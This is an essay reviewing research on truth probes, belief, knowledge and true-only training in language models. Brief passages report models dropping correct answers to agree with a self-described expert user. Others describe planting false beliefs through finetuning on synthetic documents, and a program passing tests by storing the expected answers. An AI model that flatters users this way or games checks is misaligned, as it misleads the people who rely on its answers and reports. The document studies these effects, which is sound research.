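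The July 2026 paper is theoretical, with no experiments. It proposes several tests, such as pairs of questions that differ only in whether they use the factual form, and checks that answers stay the same when the wording or language changes. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions. In the earlier 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio agreed that the plan was to build a "scrappy" first version soon, and said that the mathematics probably wouldn't strictly apply to it. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and involves testing each component at increasing scale.

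The design calls for training the predictor from scratch. Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized text could still give useful evidence about whether the approach improves accuracy. The results would be harder to interpret as evidence about meaning, because the model would already have learned from ordinary text, where "X" and "somebody wrote X" often look the same.

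A small artificial world would allow a more direct test. Researchers could invent a set of facts, write measurements that reveal them, and add statements by experts who all share the same mistakes. They could then ask the predictor two questions about each subject the experts are wrong about: what the experts would say, and what is true. If it predicted the experts' mistakes but answered the factual questions in line with the measurements, it would have learned to distinguish what the experts say from what is true. The most informative questions would be about subjects that were never measured directly, where the experts' mistake followed from a theory that measurements elsewhere had refuted. The predictor would then have to use those other measurements to reject the experts' view.

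## Whether truth signals inside models are about truth

A model's correct answers can't show whether it has learned what is true or only what its sources would say. Researchers have therefore used probes to look inside models, and have found that many represent true and false statements differently. It is harder to determine what those differences track.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers give a model statements labelled true or false and record its internal vector at the end of each one. The simplest kind of probe subtracts the average vector for the false statements from the average for the true ones to get a direction. To score a new statement, it multiplies each number in the statement's vector by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results, classifying the statement as true if the total is positive.

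Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers instead of the usual thousands. The first is positive when the names in a statement usually go together, as "Paris" and "France" do. The second is positive when the statement is true.

| Statement | Vector | Score with direction (6, 2) | Score with direction (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 1) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−3, −1) | −20 | −2 |
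| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (−3, 1) | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (3, −1) | 16 | −2 |

A probe built from the first two statements has the direction (6, 2). It gets both of them right and both negated statements wrong, because it relies mostly on which names go together. A probe built from all four has the direction (0, 2) and gets them all right.

To check whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the vector and see whether the output changes, as they did with the Othello boards. Adding (0, 2) to the vector for "Paris is in Japan" changes only the second number, from −1 to 1. If the model then classifies the statement as true, its later layers must use that number. Adding (6, 2) would change both numbers, so the same result wouldn't show which one mattered.

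### Probes that failed on "not"

Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues found a way to build a probe without any labels, which they described in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their probe gives a probability *p* to a statement and *p*′ to its negation, and training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

(1 − *p* − *p*′)² + min(*p*, *p*′)².

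The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. These probes were often more than 80% accurate. The method was attractive because it could in principle work on questions that no person can answer.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labels instead, and their probes were also accurate, but their statements contained no negations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that when negations were added, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated statements. Probes trained with Burns's method achieved a low penalty in the paper's tests but were only 50% to 57% accurate. A probe can get a penalty of zero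 just by giving every statement that contains the word "not" a probability of 0 and every other statement a probability of 1.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, then negated some and joined others with "and" or "or". In the two larger of the Meta LLaMA-2 models they tested, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate at telling true Spanish translations from false ones. These probes seem to have learned something close to truth, because it is hard to see what else they could have learned from sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" that would help with Spanish.

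They also tested whether the models used these directions. They showed a model two labelled translations and asked it to label a third, while adding the probe's direction to the model's vectors. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-averages probe trained on cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. A probe fitted by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, though it classified translations about as accurately. So two probes can classify statements about equally well even when the model relies much more on the direction found by one of them.

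Whether a probe fails on negated statements depends on which layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative statements about cities. The probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, like the direction (6, 2) in the example. In the middle layers they ranked both kinds correctly. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single direction in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, ranked every true statement above every false one, among both affirmative and negated statements.

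### What else a probe could be reading

Herrmann and Levinstein think that passing tests like these doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. Researchers can only label statements that nobody seriously disputes, and such statements also tend to be easy to verify, widely believed and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would score just as well. Training a probe without labels doesn't help, because many other properties, such as being true in Tolkien's novels, are as logically consistent as truth is.

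| What the probe might be reading | Statements that separate it from truth | What existing tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Probable text | Falsehoods in probable words, such as "Paris is not in France" | Marks and Tegmark largely rule it out |
| What people once believed | Discarded theories, such as the ether that was supposed to carry light | Sturgeon and colleagues found that it has a different direction |
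| Common opinion | Popular myths that the model has evidence against | Marks and Tegmark leave it open |
| What educated people believe | Mistakes that experts share | Marks and Tegmark leave it open |

The easiest rival explanation to rule out is that the signals track how probable text is, not whether it is true. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that ending makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across negated statements about cities and −0.89 across negated translations. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. But adding the probes' directions to the 13-billion-parameter model changed its labels, with scores of 0.70 and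 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain. They ran that test on affirmative translations, where true sentences are nearly always the probable ones (a correlation of 0.95), so their interventions are weaker evidence against this explanation than their transfer results.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares false statements that Darwin and others would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that they would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction separating these two groups was at almost exactly a right angle to the truth direction, so a claim's past popularity did not make it look true. But scientists today also reject the once-accepted claims, such as the existence of the ether, so the truth direction could still be tracking what people believe now.

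A better test of whether a probe has found truth or common opinion would use myths that are still popular, such as the claim that people use 10% of their brains. The model's training data would need to include enough evidence that the myths are false. Expert opinion is much harder to separate from truth, because the people who label the statements rely on it. A researcher in 1970 would have mislabelled the statement about stress and ulcers, and a probe that had found expert opinion would have seemed to work perfectly.

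Arithmetic can help test whether these signals track truth or common opinion, because few people have ever had an opinion about whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13, but anyone can check. However, the evidence for truth signals is weakest in cases like this. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model can recall a fact, and break down when it has to compute and store intermediate results.

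### Signals that follow the text

A truth signal could at least show that a model distinguishes what it says from what it has learned. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures. The training raised the truth signal for the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The model also defended these claims only 14% of the time when asked whether it was sure, so something inside it was evidently more stable than the role it was playing.

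Training on documents can change the truth signal much more. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 varied documents that all treated a falsehood as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. Probes trained on general knowledge then mostly classified the planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

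They also searched a smaller model for any direction that would expose the falsehoods. The search caught most of them but missed the most plausible, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. The researchers point out that a falsehood can be detectable for reasons unrelated to disbelief. For instance, their documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

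This should happen if the signal represents belief, since a person who read only wrong cookbooks would be wrong about cakes. But it should also happen if the signal represents what the training text asserts. The resistance of the inverse cube law suggests that how well a claim fits everything else the model has learned matters, not just how often the documents repeat it. Belief and what the text asserts would be even harder to tell apart in a true-only corpus, where everything the text asserts is true.

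Fiction makes the problem clearer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. One of the statements labelled true was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, even though Frodo is fictional. A signal that marks both this and a correct statement of water's boiling point as true might mean "correct according to the relevant source". The signal could still be about truth if the model takes the Frodo sentence as people usually do, as a claim about the novel, which is true.

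### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Each is a matter of degree, and they think no single one is enough.

**Accuracy** means that the state should usually be right about things the model has had a good chance to learn. Otherwise it couldn't help explain why the model performs well. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met this standard on affirmative statements but failed on negations. Herrmann and Levinstein briefly discuss models that might have mostly false beliefs because they were trained on specially selected data. For these models, they suggest asking instead whether the beliefs are reasonable given what the model has read.

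**Coherence** requires the state to respect logic and to stay the same when only the wording changes. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. The direction in *Social Priors* does well on negation. However, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that truth signals weaken across several kinds of probe and families of models when researchers make superficial changes to how a statement is presented. The paper concludes that models' truth signals depend partly on how closely a statement resembles their training text.

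**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the model's internal state should work on every subject. Otherwise, testing a probe on cities would not show whether it works on medicine. Ying and colleagues found good uniformity across their five kinds of truth, but not when models lied to please someone. They asked a model science questions, then repeated them with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at detecting when the model had switched to the user's answer, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the data together did well, so a general direction exists, but researchers had to know about this kind of lie to find it.

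**Use** requires the state to guide what the model does, as a belief would. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on the model Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. In 25 cases where the model gave a false answer, removing the probe's direction never restored the true answer, while removing a direction tied to the false answer itself restored it in 11. The false answers evidently did not depend on the probe's direction. This is a limited test of use, though, because removing a model's sense of what is true wouldn't obviously make it more truthful.

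Ying and colleagues' tests of whether a model uses its truth directions give more reason to doubt that it has a single concept of truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening directions specific to one subject slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, but strengthening the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of narrower directions that the model actually uses. If so, a probe could find "truth" in a model that had only separate concepts such as "true about geography" and "true about medicine".

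### Neither true nor false

A probe with two categories labels every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. People can look up whether Bissau is in Congo, but a model trained on no text about Bissau has no information about its location for the probe to detect. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) therefore adds a third category, "neither", for statements where the model has too little support for either answer.

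Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They invented names to make statements that no model could know about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary probes often classified these as true or false with high confidence, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains separate detectors for true, false and neither, and uses every word instead of only the last. It classified statements more accurately and transferred better between subjects. Adding its truth direction to a model also had a larger effect on the correct answer than adding one from a difference-of-averages probe (0.44 against 0.16 on their scale).

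They conclude that models don't represent true and false as simple opposites, but part of this result may come from the method. Suppose true statements have the vector (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 2), so that true and false are exact opposites. Subtracting the average of the other two groups from the true vector gives (1.5, −1), and doing the same for the false vector gives (−1.5, −1). These directions are about 113 degrees apart, not 180, only because the invented statements lie off to one side. The better supported conclusion is that a model's state for the unknown isn't just halfway between true and false.

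That would matter for a concept of truth, which includes the idea that a statement can be true even when you don't know whether it is. It would also matter for accuracy, since Zucchet and colleagues' small models lacked a usable signal for "unknown" when they made up details about unfamiliar people. But an invented name is also a strange word, so the "neither" signal might only reflect unfamiliar spelling. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need checking against real cases of ignorance.

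### An experiment with matched models

All the large models in these studies learned from text that mixes truth with error. Their truth signals may exist because such signals help predict mixed text, so they don't show what training on only true statements would produce. Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two kinds of training at small scale, and their main model developed no truth signal when every training statement was true.

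Training the two matched models of the thought experiment from the same initial weights, one on ordinary natural text and one on the true-only version, would settle more. Replacing false passages changes style as well as truth, so the researchers should also rewrite an equal number of true passages in the ordinary corpus without changing what they assert. They could train a third model on a corpus with neither false assertions nor reported falsehoods, such as "Doctors wrongly believed that stress caused most ulcers", to test whether such reports supply the contrast that false assertions would.

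They would then probe all the models on falsehoods that appear in none of the training corpora. To ensure this, they could add biographies of invented people to every corpus. If the biographies say that Ilse Brandt was born in Porto, then "Ilse Brandt was born in Turin" is false, and no corpus would contain it, even as a reported claim. The test should also include "Ilse Brandt was born in Portugal" and "Ilse Brandt was not born in Turin", which are true but also absent from every corpus. Otherwise the probe might only detect whether a sentence was in the training data.

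Researchers could test whether a signal tracks truth or expert opinion by including an invented disease in every corpus. Patient records would point to one cause, while reports would accurately quote doctors who blamed another. All of these documents would be true, so even the true-only corpus could include them. If the signal matched the doctors' claim instead of the cause in the records, it would be tracking opinion.

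The researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the model's answers changed. Reading the signal with a probe would not be enough, because the probe learns from labelled falsehoods even if the model never did, and it could find a difference in the true-only model that played no part in the model's predictions. If changing the signal worked equally well in the true-only model and the model trained on mixed text, false assertions would not be necessary for a truth representation. If the signal could be read in both models but only the mixed-text model used it, true-only training would have produced only a by-product.

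The hardest part would be removing enough falsehood. In the artificial language, the signal appeared when only one example in a thousand was false, and a filter for natural text is unlikely to get below that rate. A signal in the "true-only" model might therefore come from errors that the filter missed. Researchers could test this by training a series of models with, say, 20%, 5%, 1% and 0.2% of assertions false. If the signal stayed equally strong throughout, missed errors would be an unlikely explanation. If it faded as the share of false assertions fell, that would support the view that a model needs falsehoods to contrast with truths, though researchers would still have to guess what happens when there are none. They could avoid falsehoods entirely by generating all the text from a database of checked facts, but such text would lack much of the variety that might lead a model to represent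 truth without having seen errors.

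## What separates a reliable answer from a grounded belief

A model trained only on true statements might answer accurately, and changing its internal truth signal might change its answers. A sceptic could still deny that the model believes anything, because many things give reliable information without believing it. A grounded belief is one that someone holds because of the evidence or the facts and would revise if these changed.

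A parrot can learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red, and its reports could become as reliable as a person's. Robert Brandom, developing an idea from Wilfrid Sellars, used this example to argue that responding correctly to red things is different from judging that they are red. Hofweber and colleagues extend their point about dictionaries to tracks in the snow, which carry information about which animals have passed even though the snow has no knowledge of them. The tracks even depend on the facts in the right way, since different animals would have left different tracks.

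### Inference and reliability

According to Brandom, the difference is that a believer knows what a claim follows from and what it commits them to. Someone who calls a ball red has to accept that it is coloured and deny that it is green all over, and they can defend the claim by pointing out that the ball is scarlet. A parrot that has learned to say "red" can do none of this, and would go on saying it even if it had also learned to say "no colour".

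Unlike the parrot, a language model trained only on text has never seen anything red, but it has read millions of sentences about what red things are like and what follows from being red. On Brandom's view, every term needs inferences, but some, such as theoretical terms in physics, don't need direct observation. So he gives the model a better chance of having concepts than the parrot. He also thinks that making a claim involves taking responsibility for it, by defending it when challenged or withdrawing it. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, doubts that models do anything like this. He understands believing as committing oneself to a claim despite being uncertain of it, and finds it hard to attribute either the commitment or the hesitation to a model.

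In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Alvin Goldman argued for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. Hatchery workers learn to sort newborn chicks by sex, and in the version philosophers discuss, they can't explain how. A reliabilist would still count their beliefs about the chicks as justified. If learning from true text is a reliable process, a model's beliefs could be justified in the same way.

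But Goldman's theory distinguishes justified beliefs from unjustified ones in things that already have beliefs. It doesn't imply that the parrot has any. We also can't easily say how reliable a process is without first deciding how to describe it. A model trained on the earlier corpus of birthdays might be right about 80% of the time when answering questions about birthdays, and almost always right when the questions are about famous people's birthdays. Its answer about Einstein fits both descriptions. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

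### Five definitions of knowledge

The choice of a theory of knowledge makes a practical difference. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five definitions from philosophy, along with what each would require of a language model. It illustrates some of the definitions with Llama 3 8B's answers to questions about whether platypuses are mammals. The answers were that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals.

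| Knowledge is | Does the model know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|
| True belief that fits everything else one believes | No, because its answers about eggs conflict with it |
| Justified true belief | Yes, because it could explain step by step why they are mammals |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions on relevant matters | Yes, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is usually right |
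| True belief reached by aiming at the truth | Its answers don't settle this |
| A basic state that we can't define in terms of belief | Perhaps, but the test may only be whether it can state the fact |

The first definition is probably too strict. Many people who know about platypuses would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't. Also, nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

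Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. Only 11% of the philosophers said that language models know things now, while 54% said that they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% said that they do and 31% said that they don't. When asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. Some of this disagreement is about what "know" means, since about half of the computer scientists accepted that knowledge is true belief, while about half of the philosophers rejected that definition.

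The rest of the disagreement is easier to test. If a model's answers express beliefs, learning one thing should affect its answers to other questions, and the model should be able to distinguish what is true from what somebody thinks.

### Learning a fact in one direction

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't do this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always began with the name and others with the description.

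They then gave the model a description and asked for the name. It was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training. If the name had come first, it was never right, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the training set. Training only on true statements wouldn't prevent this, because true sentences can still give the name and description in only one order.

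Real facts showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but correctly named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4 had been trained on.

The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes reversal failures to word order, and finds that they largely disappear when training includes both orders. Some apparent failures may not be mistakes, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, knowing that Tereshkova is an engineer isn't enough to work out which engineer a question is about.

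Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by training models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested methods that hide some words and train the model to restore them. On the invented celebrities, these methods raised accuracy in the untrained direction from almost zero to 86.4% for one model and 45.0% for another. Accuracy fell back to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

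Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the successful models stored each fact once and used it in both directions. The internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In one model, a simple probe couldn't tell whether a step between internal states led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. This suggests that the models stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries, although the tests could have missed a more complicated connection. Separate entries can give the right answers in both directions, but if only one of them changes, the answers will conflict.

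People also have trouble recalling facts in reverse. Someone who has practised translating French words into English may struggle to go from English to French, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about what the words mean. A model that reasons in writing can also work around the reversal curse. If it can't recall Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it can list actors, recall each one's mother, and look for a match. The reversal curse therefore shows that a model's stored facts aren't automatically available for inference, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to make the inference.

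### Degrees of belief

Beliefs also vary in strength, and the strengths should fit together. To measure them in a language model, Hofweber and colleagues ask it "Is it the case that *p*?" and define its credence, or degree of belief, as

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Here as(*p*) is the total probability of all answers that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(*p*) is the total for all answers that disagree. A simpler version uses only "yes" and "no". Dividing by as(*p*) + ds(*p*) excludes evasive answers, which would otherwise make the credence look too low.

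Suppose we ask a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 going to evasive answers. Its credence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. When we ask whether Canberra is *not* the capital, it gives "yes" and "no" 0.30 each, for a credence of 0.50. The two credences add up to 1.30, but they should add up to 1, because exactly one of the statements is true.

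The philosopher James Joyce gave a reason for anyone who aims at truth to care about this. Each credence's score is the square of its distance from the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, and a lower total score is better.

| Credences in "is the capital" and "is not the capital" | Score if Canberra is the capital | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.890 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

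The second pair is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Joyce proved in 1998 that such an alternative exists for any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability.

Training a model only on true statements would make its coherence more informative, because contradictions in its answers could no longer come from contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues would count contradictory answers as failures of rationality.

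Coherence doesn't make a belief grounded, since a model could answer every question about a fictional place like Middle-earth with coherent credences. The formula also measures only what the model would say, so, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, it would not work for a model that could lie.

### Changing one belief

A grounded belief has to change with the evidence, and other beliefs have to change with it. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues tested this in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) by training a small model on text about a partly invented world in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where someone had studied affected what job they were likely to have. The researchers could therefore use the rules of probability to calculate how an ideal reasoner would respond to any new fact.

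The model learned more than 90% of the world's 100,000 facts. The researchers then changed single facts by adjusting its weights. In one case, they changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University. An ideal reasoner would then have changed its answer about her most likely job from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't.

Throughout the experiment, the model gave the new answer to every question that the researchers had edited. On related questions whose answers should also have changed, it agreed with the ideal reasoner 97% of the time before the edits and only 1% of the time afterwards.

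The model also failed to connect a statement with the claim that it is true. Its training text included many sentences ending in "is true" or "is false", but the model memorised sentences containing "true" without learning to use the word. After learning where Coates had studied, it still did not accept that the statement saying so was true. Deflationists regard this connection as the core of the concept of truth.

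The model had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues say a larger one might do better. But they also give a reason to expect problems at any size. Pretraining text doesn't change while a model learns from it, so training never requires the model to revise what it has learned when it gets new information. This would still be the case if all the text were true.

### Holding on to a belief

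*Large Language Epistemology*, a blog post, argues that models lack real beliefs because they give in when challenged, while a person would defend what they believe. Slocum and colleagues found that whether a model gives in depends on how it came to accept the claim. They compared models that had learned a falsehood from thousands of documents with models given only a persuasive prompt asserting it.

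Both kinds of model used the falsehood in related tasks. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F would use that temperature when writing software for an oven. But the prompted models often abandoned the claim under pressure. The models trained on documents mostly kept it, even when told that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also kept most claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning before answering made little difference.

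The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law treated the claim inconsistently across tasks. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

If a model keeps a claim when challenged, its answers are stable, but this may also be a sign that they aren't grounded. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F should change their mind after hearing good arguments or burning a cake. When challenged, some of the models used details from the invented documents to support the falsehood. A better test would compare how a model responds to good and bad arguments, since only good ones should change a grounded belief.

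Training can make a model answer consistently from a claim without giving it evidence that the claim is true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to treat whatever appeared in a special part of its prompt as something it already knew. They used up to 10,000 false facts in training and tested the model on new ones. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. They also searched the model's internal activity for words like "false" and "wrong", and found little sign that it represented the facts as false.

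The model gave in to challenges more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. It also often acted as if it believed a claim just because someone had typed it in the right place. By contrast, training on a single falsehood weakened models' ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. So even a well-established falsehood can damage what a model has learned about other things.

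### Telling belief from fact

Revising a belief also requires understanding that people can believe things that aren't true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested whether models understand this about their users. In one task, a user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. Models did much better on questions about someone else's belief (80.7%) than about the user's own (54.4%). They also only weakly grasped that nobody can know something false.

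*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports tests of 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

These results may make the models look more confused than they are. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the task with ten newer models whose weights are public. The models often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question about the user. When a model's written reasoning included such a check, it answered 25.1% of the questions about false beliefs correctly, compared with 75.8% otherwise. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%,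 while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%.

The results also depended on the user's wording. On average, models did 50 percentage points better on true claims than on false ones when the user said "I vaguely remember", but 14 points worse when the user said "I seriously doubt". Most of the failures therefore seem to come from answering the wrong question. Even with the instruction, though, the models got about one in five false beliefs wrong. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, which may do better.

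### When a capital moves

Two systems can both answer every question about capitals correctly and still differ in what they have learned. Suppose the first stores a separate answer to each question, while the second stores facts about places and works out its answers from them. In early December 1991, both correctly give Lagos as Nigeria's capital. On 12 December, the government moves the capital to Abuja, and someone gives each system the sentence "The capital of Nigeria is now Abuja." The first system updates its answer to the question about Nigeria's capital, while the second updates the stored fact it uses to work out its answers.

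| Question | Both systems before | First system after | Second system after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Nigeria's capital? | Lagos | Abuja | Abuja |
| Which country has Abuja as its capital? | None | None | Nigeria |
| Is Nigeria's capital on the coast? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it true that Lagos is Nigeria's capital? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What was Nigeria's capital in 1985? | Lagos | Lagos | Lagos |
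| What is Nigeria's largest city? | Lagos | Lagos | Lagos |

The first system now gets three of the six answers wrong. It fails in the same ways as the models in the experiments, which failed to reverse facts, to draw further conclusions from them, or to treat a newly learned statement as true. The last two answers should stay the same, and a system that replaced "Lagos" with "Abuja" everywhere would get them wrong. In a similar example from Fierro and colleagues, a footballer moves to a club abroad, and a model that learns of the transfer should also change its answers about which league he plays in and where he lives.

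No accuracy test before the move could have distinguished the two systems. But even the second system's belief may not be grounded. Suppose the announcement is a forgery. A system that had recorded the announcement as its reason for the change would return to its earlier answer, Lagos, and give that source less weight in future. A system that had only overwritten its old answer would have no reason to change it back.

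A current chatbot that found the announcement in a web search would probably answer all six questions correctly, because models are good at drawing conclusions from text in their context. But the search wouldn't change the model's weights, so in the next conversation it would answer from its old training data unless it had the search result or a saved note. In this respect, the chatbot and its sources together may behave more like a believer than the model does alone.

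### Perception, tools and checkable answers

A system can also have sources other than text, such as the camera that Hofweber and colleagues suggest. The camera has to show what is actually there. Training on pictures isn't enough, since a model that has learned from comic books doesn't perceive anything. *Large Language Epistemology* gives the example of driverless cars, which predict how the traffic around them will move and keep updating their representation of the road from their sensors. Perception of this kind can ground beliefs about a system's surroundings, but it can't directly ground beliefs about what happened in 1850.

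Tools vary in what they add. A search engine mostly provides more text, although the text may be newer and have a named source. A calculator gives an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the sum it is given. Running a program shows what it does, even if its documentation is wrong. A model connected to laboratory instruments could make measurements that nobody has made before.

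Developers can also use such checks in training. A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Developers can reward a model for proofs that the checker accepts, or for programs that pass a set of tests, rather than for matching text or pleasing a rater.

Proof checkers largely avoid the problem of the 1970 textbooks, where a model might learn to say what its source would say instead of what is true. A correctly built proof checker is never wrong about whether a proof is valid, so it has no mistakes for a model to learn. But somebody still has to translate the original question into the checker's formal language. If they translate it badly, the model may prove something other than what they wanted to know.

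Program tests are weaker because they cover only some cases. Suppose developers test a sorting program on three lists. A program that stores the three right answers will pass even though it can't sort. Training that rewards passing the tests would reward this program as much as one that works. More tests, or tests that the model can't predict, make it harder to pass this way.

These methods tie a model to the truth most closely in mathematics, programming, and games with fixed rules. They also help in parts of science where an experiment can give a quick, clear result, but much less in history, biography, or politics, where most of the evidence is what people wrote. A model that has learned to prove theorems may have become more careful in general, but training on proofs gives it no new connection to Nigeria.

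Such training also exposes a model to its own errors without giving it anything false to read. When a model writes and runs a program that fails, it has both its attempt and the result in its context. If it then finds and corrects the mistake, it has treated its own answer as something that could be wrong, which it can't practice by training on a true-only corpus. This works best when the model sees the failure and has to respond to it. If the developers only use failures to adjust its weights, the model undergoes only the change of mind that Davidson distinguished from surprise.

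### Relying on other people

One reply is that most human beliefs also rest on testimony. Few people have checked that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and nobody can confirm their own date of birth from memory. If beliefs learned from other people can be grounded, it seems unfair to dismiss a model's beliefs because they come from text.

This is a good reply to the view that each belief needs its own observation. It is a weaker reply to the view that a believer must be able to treat testimony as evidence. People can remember who told them something, doubt it when they learn that the speaker was lying, and compare it with what they have seen. They do this imperfectly, and they forget the sources of most of what they know. But they also act on their beliefs and sometimes find out that they were wrong. Someone who goes to Lagos to visit a ministry that has moved to Abuja will soon learn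 of the mistake.

Pretrained models have little of this grounding. Hofweber and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what would count as evidence for a language model, and that fine-tuning changes a model from outside, without the model responding to reasons. But models may be able to learn something about which sources to trust. Hase and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned more from the kind of text that was more useful for predicting later text, which resembles relying on a good source.

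Training only on true statements would give a model no reason to learn when to believe a source, and no practice in deciding, because every source in the corpus would be right.
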